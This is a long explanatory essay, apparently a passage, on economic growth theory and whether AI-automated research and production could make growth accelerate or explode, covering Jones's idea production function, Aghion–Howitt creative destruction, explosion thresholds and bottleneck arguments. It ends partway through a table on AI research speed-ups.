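# Can AI-automated research keep growth accelerating, or will the returns to innovation collapse?

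## How research drives growth and why inventors invest in it

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually measured per person. Adjusted for prices, income per person in the United States rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to $33,000 at the start of this century, according to Jones (2004) in *Growth and Ideas*. More machines and buildings alone cannot explain a rise of that size, because each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before. Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, economists have attributed lasting growth to better technology. American growth has stayed very close to 1.8 percent a year for a century, as Jones and Vollrath report in *Introduction to Economic Growth*. But growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

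Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a second acceleration in growth. Better technology comes largely from research, and until recently people did nearly all of it. If machines take over that work, the amount of research will no longer depend on how many people are available to do it. Economists disagree about what would follow, and their disagreement goes back to two theories that predate today's AI. One describes how research effort turns into new technology. The other describes what an inventor earns, and so why anyone pays for research.

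### How effort turns into ideas

Ideas differ from other goods because any number of people can use the same one at once. Two factories can build a computer chip from the same design, but they cannot both use the same machine at the same time. Economists call goods like ideas *nonrival*. A firm that wants to make twice as many chips needs twice the factories, materials and staff, but it does not need to invent the chip again. If it doubles those inputs and also gets a better design, its output more than doubles. Jones bases his whole account of growth on this property. Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, so one discovery can make everybody richer.

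Paul Romer put purposeful research at the centre of a growth model in 1990. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed that model to fit the data better, and the equation at its core is now the usual *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas from earlier research, and θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between zero and one and accounts for duplication. If two laboratories race to design the same chip, the slower one adds nothing, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the number of discoveries. The textbook name for this is "stepping on toes".

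Most of the argument depends on φ (phi), the exponent on the stock of ideas, which combines two opposing effects. Old ideas make later researchers more productive, as calculus, the laser and the integrated circuit did. But researchers also tend to find the obvious things first, which makes later discoveries harder. φ is positive if the first effect is stronger, negative if the second is stronger, and zero if they cancel.

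Growth is the percentage rise in A, so dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = θ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If research effort stays constant, growth slows when φ is below one, because the bottom of the fraction gets larger as ideas accumulate. When φ is exactly one, the stock of ideas drops out of the fraction and growth stays constant. When φ is above one, growth rises as ideas accumulate. Each economy in the table starts with 100 ideas, discovers new ones at an initial rate of 10 a year, and never adds a researcher.

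| φ | Growth at a stock of 100 | Growth at 400 | Growth at 1,600 | Years from 100 to 400 | Years from 400 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10 | 5 |

With φ at 0.5, the yearly number of new ideas rises from 10 to 20 to 40, but the stock of ideas rises faster, so growth slows. Jones and Vollrath give a simpler example with φ at zero, in which researchers find a hundred new ideas in every period. Growth still falls towards zero, because a hundred is a smaller and smaller share of what people already know. With φ at 1.5, each fourfold increase in the stock takes half as long as the one before. The waits of 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to 20 years, at which point the stock of ideas is, in theory, infinite.

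Growth is *steady* when its percentage rate stays constant and *tapering* when the rate falls towards zero, although a tapering economy may keep getting richer. Growth is *accelerating* while its rate is rising, even if the rise later stops, as when the rate moves from 2 to 4 percent and stays there. It is *explosive* if the rate keeps rising. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes explosions in which the rate rises without bound but is finite at every date from those in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call the second kind a *singularity*. No real economy will produce infinite output, so a singularity in a model is best read as a period of very fast growth that ends when something outside the model stops it.

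History suggests that φ is below one. Romer's original model set φ equal to one, which implies that growth should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Research effort has increased enormously over the past century, but American growth has not. Jones and Vollrath conclude that the record rules out a φ of one or more, since a φ above one would make growth accelerate even with a constant population. A large positive φ, such as 0.8, remains possible.

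Growth stayed steady for a century because research effort kept rising. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, growth settles where the top and bottom of the fraction rise together, at λn ÷ (1−φ). With λ at 1, φ at 0.5 and researchers increasing by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives an example in which each step up in technology takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of inventors doubles every century, the world climbs one step a century. If it doubles every fifty years, the world climbs two. If it stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the last. A government that moves more of the population into research gets faster growth for a while and a permanently higher level of income, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was.

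The same algebra gives the *return to research effort*, which is the percentage gain in technology that a one percent rise in research effort eventually brings. If technology is measured by the stock of ideas, the return is λ ÷ (1−φ). At λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 the return is 2, so an economy that permanently doubles its research effort ends up with four times the technology it would otherwise have had. At φ = −1, with λ unchanged, the return is 0.5. The immediate effect of extra researchers depends only on λ. The rest comes later, as their discoveries help or hinder the researchers who follow them.

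### Why anyone pays for research

Nonrivalry makes research hard to pay for. Jones gives the example of a drug for high blood pressure. Finding the formula may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After that, doubling the supply of pills takes only a second factory, more biochemists and more ingredients. If any manufacturer could use the formula from the first day, competition would push the price down to the cost of making a pill, and nobody would recover the cost of the research. An inventor who relies on sales therefore needs to be able to charge more than the production cost for some time, through a patent, secrecy or a head start.

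In 1992, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built a theory about how that period ends. They used economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of *creative destruction*, in which a better product or technology replaces an existing one and the earlier innovator's profits stop. The two shared the 2025 economics prize for this work, and the Nobel Prize (2025) committee gives a simple version of the theory in its scientific background to the award.

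In that version, a newcomer spends money on research into an existing product. The research may fail. If it succeeds, the newcomer can make the product at a quality higher by a fixed factor, say 1.2, and becomes the monopolist. The old maker's patent is still valid, but nobody wants the version it covers any more. The newcomer did not have to repeat the old maker's research, because it started from the quality already on the market. Some years later, another newcomer replaces it in the same way. In a typical year, more than a tenth of American firms enter or leave the market. Industries with more exits also tend to have faster productivity growth, although this is a correlation. In the studies the committee cites, entry and exit together account for only about a quarter of productivity growth, or somewhat more.

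What is an innovation worth if it can end like this? Write π for its yearly profit, r for the interest rate, g for the rate at which the profit grows while it lasts, and z for the *replacement rate*, the chance per year that a newer innovation displaces it. An investor could sell the innovation for its value V and earn rV in interest. Keeping it must pay equally well. The owner gets the profit π and a gain of gV as the profit grows, and must expect an average loss of zV from replacement. So rV = π + gV − zV, which rearranges to

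V = π ÷ (r + z − g)

*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) uses this form, while the prize committee assumes constant profit, so g is zero. The form holds as long as r + z is larger than g.

Suppose an innovation earns $15 million a year, the interest rate is 7 percent, and profits grow by 2 percent a year. If the replacement rate is 10 percent, the innovation lasts ten years on average and is worth $15 million ÷ (0.07 − 0.02 + 0.10), or $100 million. If the replacement rate doubles to 20 percent, the average life falls to five years and the value to $60 million. At 30 percent, the value is about $43 million. A research project that costs $80 million is therefore a good investment only at the 10 percent replacement rate.

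A larger market can make up the loss. With replacement at 20 percent, the value returns to $100 million if more buyers raise the yearly profit from $15 million to $25 million. It also returns to $100 million if profit grows by 12 percent a year instead of 2, but faster growth is less dependable because it tends to raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon are less willing to save. In the committee's model, with standard assumptions about how households value consumption, each extra point of economic growth adds roughly a point to the interest rate. If growth in both the economy and the innovator's profit rises from 2 to 4 percent, the interest rate rises from 7 to 9 percent, which cancels the benefit of faster profit growth and leaves the innovation worth $60 million. To make up the loss, the market has to be larger when the product appears or grow faster than the economy.

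The replacement rate depends on other people's research. As long as an innovation is worth more than the research behind it costs, newcomers keep entering. Their research speeds up replacement, which lowers V until research only breaks even. A larger market or more productive research therefore partly results in faster replacement. In the model, growth consists of these replacements, each of which improves a product and ends the previous firm's profits. If one product line in ten improves each year, and each improvement is worth 20 percent, the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

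Aghion and Howitt's account of incentives is compatible with Jones's equation. Their original model in effect had φ equal to one, as Jones points out, but later economists have combined the two. Jones and Vollrath find that the long-run growth rate is the same whether technology advances through new kinds of product or better versions of old ones.

### Two meanings of "returns"

Economists use the word "returns" in both theories, and much confusion about AI and growth comes from mixing up its meanings. The return to research effort is a fact about technology and doesn't involve prices. The *private return to innovation* is what the innovator earns relative to the cost, which the formula for V helps to determine. The *social return to innovation* is what everyone together gains relative to the cost. If rivals copy a drug formula on the first day, the research may have been very productive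 and the social return high because the drug saves many lives, but the private return is dismal because the inventor earns nothing.

An innovator's profit can also exceed the value the innovation adds. Suppose an innovation raises a product's quality from 100 to 120. The winner collects the profit on all 120, though only 20 of it is new. The rest is *business stealing*, the part of an innovator's profit that comes from earlier innovators. The existing maker would gain only the extra 20 by improving its own product, which is why newcomers do all the innovating in the basic model. Other effects make the innovator's profit smaller than the benefit to society. Society keeps the improvement for good, since the next inventor starts from 120, while the innovator's income ends when its product is replaced. A monopolist also captures only part of what its product is worth to buyers, and it sells too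 little because it charges more than cost. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether a market does too much research or too little.

Jones and Williams modeled whether the economy does too much or too little research. In their model, creative destruction encourages research by letting inventors take profits from others, and discourages it because inventors may later lose those profits themselves. The first effect is stronger, so creative destruction by itself leads to too much research. Once they add the benefits that buyers and later researchers receive without paying for them, the economy does too little research unless duplication is extreme and interest rates are very high. Their earlier work used statistical estimates of the returns to research, and put the best level of research spending at four times the actual level or more. Both results rest on twentieth-century data, and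 could change if new inventions replaced old ones much faster.

AI could make researchers more productive even as innovations become less profitable. Discoveries might then come easily to anyone who looked for them, while fewer and fewer firms had a reason to look. So higher research productivity does not show that research is profitable, and falling profits from innovation do not show that ideas are running out.

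Economists who expect growth to accelerate argue that a richer economy can build more machine researchers, whose discoveries make it richer still. In some models, this leads to a singularity. Others reply that research and production contain *bottlenecks*, essential tasks that improve slowly, and that these will limit growth however fast everything else improves. A more pessimistic argument is that faster invention shortens the life of each innovation until inventing is no longer profitable and growth tapers off. Aghion and colleagues raise a version of this argument for the case in which some steps of research still need people. Trammell and Korinek reviewed these models and concluded that automating research alone might speed growth up or might leave it bounded, depending in part on how well many machines can do research in parallel.

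## The case that automated research makes growth accelerate

For most of history, better technology supported more people, and more people found more ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer traced this loop over the past million years. As Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so larger populations grew faster. The equations Kremer fitted to this record lead to a singularity. The loop broke in the modern era, when higher incomes stopped leading to larger populations.

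AI could restore the feedback loop between output and ideas, because a rich economy can manufacture more computers but not more human researchers. If computers do research, their ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more computers, and those computers find more ideas. Growth accelerates if each round of the loop yields more than the last.

### The condition for explosive growth

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, sequencing genomes and running experiments, some of which machines already do. They start with a cautious case in which the remaining tasks are essential and only people can do them. A single burst of automation then makes the economy richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, provided φ is below one. But if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers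 can focus on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research effort keeps growing.

Suppose 1−φ is 3 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. With no duplication of effort, the stock of ideas grows by a third of a percent a year. If automation adds another 5 percent a year to the growth of effective effort, ideas grow by 2 percent a year, which is six times as fast but still a constant rate.

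Full automation of research can make growth explosive. When machines do all the research, the number of new ideas per year is K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines and A is the stock of ideas. Ideas raise output, and some of that output is invested in more machines, so K rises along with A and the number of new ideas per year grows roughly as A^(1+φ). Any φ above zero is then enough for a singularity, even if people still do all the work of production, whereas with a fixed number of human researchers growth accelerates only if φ is above one.

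Aghion and colleagues then show that a singularity does not require full automation either. They use two equations:

output = A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^β × S^λ × A^φ

L is the number of workers and S is the number of human researchers, and both stay fixed. α (alpha) is the share of production tasks that machines do, and β (beta) is the share of research tasks that machines do. σ (sigma) is the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more ideas, with the same machines and workers. As before, λ describes duplication and φ describes the effect of old ideas on new ones. A fixed share of output goes into building machines.

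Multiplying the inputs together assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Then enough progress in the tasks machines do can always make up for slow progress in the others, so no bottleneck stops growth. Aghion and colleagues themselves consider an elasticity below one more natural, and in that case growth could explode only if machines did every task.

To find the condition, follow a 1 percent rise in ideas round the loop. It raises output by σ percent. Some of the extra output becomes machines, which raise output further, which pays for more machines. If output and machines end up growing at the same rate, then

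growth of K = σ × growth of A + α × growth of K

which rearranges to

growth of K = σ ÷ (1−α) × growth of A

The second half of the loop runs from machines back to ideas. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, which is proportional to K^β ÷ A^(1−φ). For that rate to hold steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so

growth of A = β ÷ (1−φ) × growth of K

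A 1 percent rise in ideas therefore leads to σ ÷ (1−α) percent more machines, and each percent of extra machines leads to β ÷ (1−φ) percent more ideas. The product of the two fractions is the *loop gain*. Growth explodes if the loop gain is above one, that is, if

σ × β > (1−α) × (1−φ)

The left side contains the forces that drive the loop, namely the effect of ideas on output and the machines' share of research. The resistance is on the right side, where 1−α is the share of production that still depends on a fixed number of workers and 1−φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

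This argument shows where growth stops being steady, but it does not prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date. The published proof contained an error, which Philip Trammell found and corrected. In December 2025, Charles Jones gave the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro as a test, and it produced a shorter proof, which Jones (2026) published in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. The trick is to work with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ) in place of K and A. Leaving aside the wearing out of machines, the rate of change of k then depends only on a, and the rate of change of a depends only on k:

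rate of change of k ∝ a^(σ÷(1−φ))

rate of change of a ∝ k^(β÷(1−α))

The loop gain is the product of the two exponents. Combining the equations shows that the rate at which *a* rises is eventually at least proportional to a power of *a*, and that this power is above one exactly when the loop gain is. If the loop gain is above one, each doubling of *a* takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Wear on machines slows the process but cannot stop it.

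The table shows the share of research tasks that machines must do more than for growth to explode when σ is 1. The middle column uses 1−φ = 3, close to the historical estimates for the whole economy. The right-hand column uses 1−φ = 1, where old ideas neither help nor hinder the search for new ones.

| Share of production tasks machines do (α) | Share of research tasks needed if 1−φ = 3 | Share of research tasks needed if 1−φ = 1 |
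|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.95 (impossible) | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (impossible) | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An α of 0.35 is close to capital's share of income today. At that value, the required β in the middle column is 0.65 × 3, or 1.95, which is impossible because machines can't do more than 100 percent of research. With α at 0.8, the required β falls to 0.2 × 3, or 60 percent of research tasks. If machines did 70 percent, a 1 percent rise in ideas would lead to 5 percent more machines, which would lead to 1.17 percent more ideas, then 1.36 percent in the next round, with each increase larger than the last.

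### Automating research alone

The first row of the table also shows how little automated research might achieve by itself. If machines do all the research but only 35 percent of production, and 1−φ is 3, a 1 percent rise in ideas leads to 1.54 percent more machines, which then produce 0.51 percent more ideas. The next round adds 0.26 percent and the one after 0.13 percent. Including the original 1 percent, the gains total about 2 percent, so the feedback roughly doubles the first gain and then dies out. To pass the threshold with fully automated research, machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of production.

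Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research might not be enough by itself. But they conclude that automating production would speed growth up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, because machines could then build more machines without needing workers.

In the simplest version, machines can replace workers completely, and output is A × K + B × L, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. B is the productivity of workers, and A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If A rises, growth accelerates, so the stock might double in one year and triple in the next, and we don't need a new theory of research to explain why.

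Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people value consumption over time, households getting richer cannot reduce their saving fast enough to prevent the acceleration. Land and natural resources are a more serious constraint, because machines cannot make more of them. If these fixed resources account for a constant 5 percent of income, growth settles at a steady rate instead of rising without limit. With machines accounting for the other 95 percent, technology that improves by 1 percent a year produces growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when machines account for 33 percent of income.

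Trammell and Korinek also doubt that society could postpone full automation forever. Suppose engineers can build a machine that does everything a worker does, but only at a very high price. As the economy grows, wages rise, and eventually the machine is cheaper than the worker. This argument doesn't establish when this would happen, but it doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough in AI.

The outcome is less certain for research, where a thousand copies of one AI scientist may all try the same experiment. Aghion and colleagues add that AI could remove one obstacle to research but leave another. Human scientists take ever longer to learn what their predecessors knew, and AI may avoid this problem because it can absorb far more of that knowledge. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI will also have only harder ones left to find.

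### Research fields that help one another

The models discussed so far contain only one kind of idea. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into fields whose discoveries help one another. Better computer chips let AI companies build better AI models, which in turn help design chips. Google has reportedly used an AI system, AlphaChip, to help design every generation of its own AI chips since 2020. Unless otherwise noted, the model and estimates below come from the paper's January 2026 version, not the later version with a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper number.

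Suppose that in both software and hardware research, a 1 percent improvement in the field's own technology raises its yearly flow of new ideas by 0.5 percent. Growth in either field alone would slow, because the flow of ideas rises by a smaller percentage than the technology. Now suppose that a 1 percent improvement in one field also raises the flow of ideas in the other by 0.6 percent. If both technologies improve by 1 percent, both flows rise by 1.1 percent, which is more than the technologies improved, so growth accelerates in both fields. If each field raised the other's flow by only 0.4 percent, both flows would rise by 0.9 percent, and growth would slow.

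Real fields are less evenly matched, so Davidson and colleagues put all the effects into a matrix, a grid in which each row shows how much one field gains from its own progress and from progress in the others. They then find the mix of improvements for which the flow of ideas in every field rises by the same multiple of that field's improvement. That multiple is the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix, and growth explodes whenever it is above one. In the example it is 1.1. When two fields would each slow down alone, each one's effect on itself falls short of one, here by 0.5. Growth then explodes if the product of the effects between the fields (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) exceeds the product of these shortfalls (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

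Investment adds another row and column to the grid. With one field of research and one stock of capital, the eigenvalue test becomes the inequality of Aghion and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues apply it to figures for the economy before AI, in which capital has a 10 percent share in research and a 40 percent share in production, and 1−φ is 3.4. The left side is then 0.1 and the right side is 0.6 × 3.4, or about 2. These figures do not suggest an explosion, so any case for one has to rest on how far AI changes them.

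The full cost of building a leading AI model rose about tenfold every two years for six years. At that pace, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1 percent of American output. Investment cannot keep rising that fast unless AI also enlarges the economy that funds it.

In the full model, AI does a share of the tasks in software research, hardware research, all other research, and the production of goods and services. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy buys, how good they are, and how efficiently the software uses them. Software is nonrival, so an improvement benefits every chip at once, but running another copy of an AI worker requires buying more chips.

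The eigenvalue condition for this economy has a simple interpretation. Suppose AI labour rises by 1 percent. Write f for the share of tasks that AI does in a sector and r for the return to research effort there. Production rises by f percent once other capital has caught up, and the economy can buy that many more chips. Software improves by f × r percent, and so does the quality of chips, each with its own f and r. Other research raises technology in general by f × r percent. That raises output by a larger amount, f × r divided by labour's share of income, because capital grows too, and the extra output again pays for chips. All four effects increase AI labour, so the condition is

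f(production) + f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) + f(other research) × r(other research) ÷ labour share > 1

The sum is a loop gain for the whole economy. If it is above one, a 1 percent rise in AI labour leads to a further rise of more than 1 percent, and growth explodes. The model assumes that fixed shares of output go into chips and other capital, whether or not an inventor could expect to earn back the cost of an invention.

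### Why 13 percent could be enough

Davidson and colleagues evaluate the condition using historical estimates of the return to research effort and a labour share of 0.6. The last column of the table shows how much each sector adds to the sum at the threshold for explosive growth, assuming AI does the same share of tasks in every sector.

| Sector | Return to research effort | Weight in the condition | Contribution at the threshold |
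|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 5 | 0.66 |
| Software research | about 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Production | none | 1 | 0.13 |
| Other research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The weights add up to 7.53, and 1 ÷ 7.53 is about 0.13, so AI would need to do only about 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. If a tenth of output depends on land or other fixed resources, the figure rises only to 14 percent.

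Hardware accounts for two-thirds of the total because past research on chips had far higher returns than research elsewhere. Computing has improved by many orders of magnitude, and although research effort rose too, each 1 percent increase in effort eventually made chips 5 percent better. If AI worked only in hardware research, automating 20 percent of it would be enough. If hardware research were left to people, AI would have to automate half of software research and half of production.

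One task in hardware research therefore counts as much as five tasks in production or nearly ten in general research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio between hardware research and production at about ten, but the formula in the January version gives five.

The 13 percent threshold assumes that hardware research will keep yielding the same rate of return as in the past. The smallest features on leading chips are already about 2 nanometres, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits may be close. If hardware research were removed from the condition, the other three weights would add up to 2.53, and the threshold would triple to about 40 percent. Chip research also involves physical experiments that AI may be unable to carry out until robots improve.

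The software estimate has a different weakness, which is that it comes from chess programs and computer vision rather than from the AI systems that would do the research. The return to research effort in those two fields ranged from 0.83 to 1.3. This range includes values on both sides of one, the point at which fully automated software research could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Software research could accelerate this way on its own if the return were 1.3, but would need help from another sector if it were 0.83.

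Growth responds slowly to automation at first and then very quickly, because the effects of successive rounds of feedback add up. If each round is half the size of the one before, they total twice the first. If each is nine-tenths the size, they total ten times the first, and if each is as large as the one before, the total has no limit. In the January version, 8 percent automation across all sectors doubles the long-run growth rate, and 13 percent makes it explode. An economy could therefore be more than halfway to the threshold while its growth still looked fairly ordinary.

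Output might take many decades to take off in an economy just above the threshold, as Davidson and colleagues point out in their column. The January version contains no estimate of timing, but the NBER version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), gives one from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

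The January formula helps explain why so little automation outside software is enough. Fully automating software research contributes about 1 to the sum, which alone puts the economy roughly at the threshold. Automating five percent of hardware research adds 0.25, and the other two sectors add about 0.08, for a total of about 1.33. The speed comes from two trends that are already very fast. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and better software has cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

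The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, as the column makes clear. In the NBER version, an explosion is still possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This claim is weaker than the six-year date because it depends on a rate of automation that the model does not predict.

Another difficulty is how these models count AI labour. They treat doubling the number of chips or doubling the efficiency of the software as doubling the number of workers, and they assume that enough workers can do any research job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can do)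 from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). More copies of a mediocre researcher may add little if the next advance needs a better one. But progress could also be faster than the standard models allow, because AI could improve the quality of its successors as well as increase their number.

Most of these models share the same idea production function, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. Trammell notes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that work on automated research has relied almost entirely on models of the type Jones introduced in 1995. If the shared function is wrong for research in general, the error will affect nearly all of the estimates.

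### The time it takes to go round the loop

Toby Ord of Oxford University accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but thinks that these equations make a singularity look too easy. The equations assume that each improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. In practice, an AI system has to design a successor, and a company has to train and deploy it, before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*.

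A singularity needs infinitely many generations within a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. If each generation took six months, only twenty would fit into ten years, and twenty finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Capability could double in the first generation, quadruple in the second and rise a thousandfold in the tenth, and it would still be finite on every date.

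The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets this requirement. In his case, computers double in speed every two years, and then AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth three months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite.

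A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, but that alone is not enough. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their sum has no limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one. If the times shrink too slowly, no size of improvement is enough. When they shrink fast enough, a singularity is possible even if each generation adds the same amount of capability as the last, or slightly less. The rapid growth in the standard equations therefore comes mostly from a shrinking generation time that does not appear in them.

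Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system may be able to rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for training a new model take months to develop and apply. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops considerably, but each probably has a minimum length.

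This is a particular problem for Davidson and colleagues' estimates. Hardware research contributes most to their 13 percent threshold, and hardware has some of the longest generation times, because a factory has to be built before its chips can help design the next one. The six-year simulation depends less on hardware, since AI does all the software research and little else, but training and testing new models still take time.

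Growth can still accelerate greatly without a singularity. If the gain from each generation rises more than in proportion to capability, growth keeps speeding up even with a fixed generation time, although output is finite on every date. Ord thinks it more plausible that each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. Growth then accelerates while AI shortens the generations, and levels off at a much higher rate once they cannot get any shorter. If each generation is 20 percent better than the last, one generation a year gives 20 percent annual growth, while one a month makes capability almost nine times as high after a year. Capability would eventually approach a ceiling, but perhaps only after rising by many orders of magnitude.

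Ord thinks even a one-off speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made its own development ten times faster and nothing else changed, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

Ord's analysis also implies that a loop gain above one over the past few years is only some evidence for an explosion, and a gain below one is only some evidence against it. A singularity depends on how the whole process behaves at levels of capability that nobody has yet observed, and returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

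## The case that tasks machines cannot do hold growth back

Economists who doubt that growth will explode think most models of explosive growth get production wrong by letting rapid progress in one task make up for slow progress in another. They see tasks as *weak links*, each of them essential, so the slowest to improve ends up limiting total output. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs people to lift, wash and comfort its patients, so the number of patients it can treat depends on those workers. William Baumol applied the same idea to whole economies in 1967. As machines make some goods ever cheaper, those goods take up a smaller share of spending, and growth comes to depend on the services that hardly improve.

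This view can hold even if AI meets expectations, because it concerns the work that remains after AI has done everything it can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect that for at least several decades people will still do some jobs, such as looking after a dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class.

### Why unlimited output of one task is not enough

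Suppose that a product needs design and assembly in equal measure, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Then

output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/assembly)

With one unit each of design and assembly, output is 1. If AI increases design tenfold while assembly stays the same, output is 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or 1.82. If design becomes unlimited, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and output is 2, after which only more assembly can raise it. The table shows the result for three elasticities, with assembly fixed at 1.

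| Design | Output if elasticity is 0.3 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

The last column is the case that Aghion and colleagues used when they derived their condition for an explosion. At any elasticity below one, output has a ceiling. Write e for the elasticity and s for the share of spending that goes to the tasks that become infinitely productive. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

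(1 ÷ (1−s))^(e ÷ (1−e))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. By this formula, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider an AI that does half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, but more than triples at 0.75. The argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is well below one.

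Spending on computers provides some evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. Most of the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put the elasticity between machines and workers at 0.3 to 0.7. They treat such estimates as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines.

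The gains in these examples are also small because nobody changes jobs. In the example where AI does half of all paid work, the displaced workers produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the output of those jobs would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would then rise from just under a fifth to nearly a half, even with no new machines for the remaining tasks. Bottlenecks would still limit the gain, but much less than the first figure suggests.

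### How much AI could speed up research

Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 model with Aghion and Charles Jones, has worked out what they imply for a laboratory with a fixed budget. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that the gain from AI depends on three things: the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. His formula for the immediate increase in the pace of research is

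speed-up = [s × p^−(1−e) × (1 − h(1−m)) ÷ m + h(1−s)]^(−1 ÷ (1−e))

Here s is the share of research spending that now goes to machines, and m is the share of research tasks that machines now do. AI then makes machines p times as productive on average, and people keep a fraction h of the tasks they do today. The elasticity between research tasks is e. The first term in the brackets shrinks as machines improve, and the second shrinks as people hand tasks over to machines.

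In Jones's main example, machines receive a third of the spending and do half the tasks, and the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose AI takes over half of the human tasks and machines become 100 times as productive. The first term is 1/3 × 1/10 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 0.05. The second is 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.333. They add up to 0.383, and raising this to the power of −2 gives a 6.8-fold speed-up. The table applies the formula to other cases.

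| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

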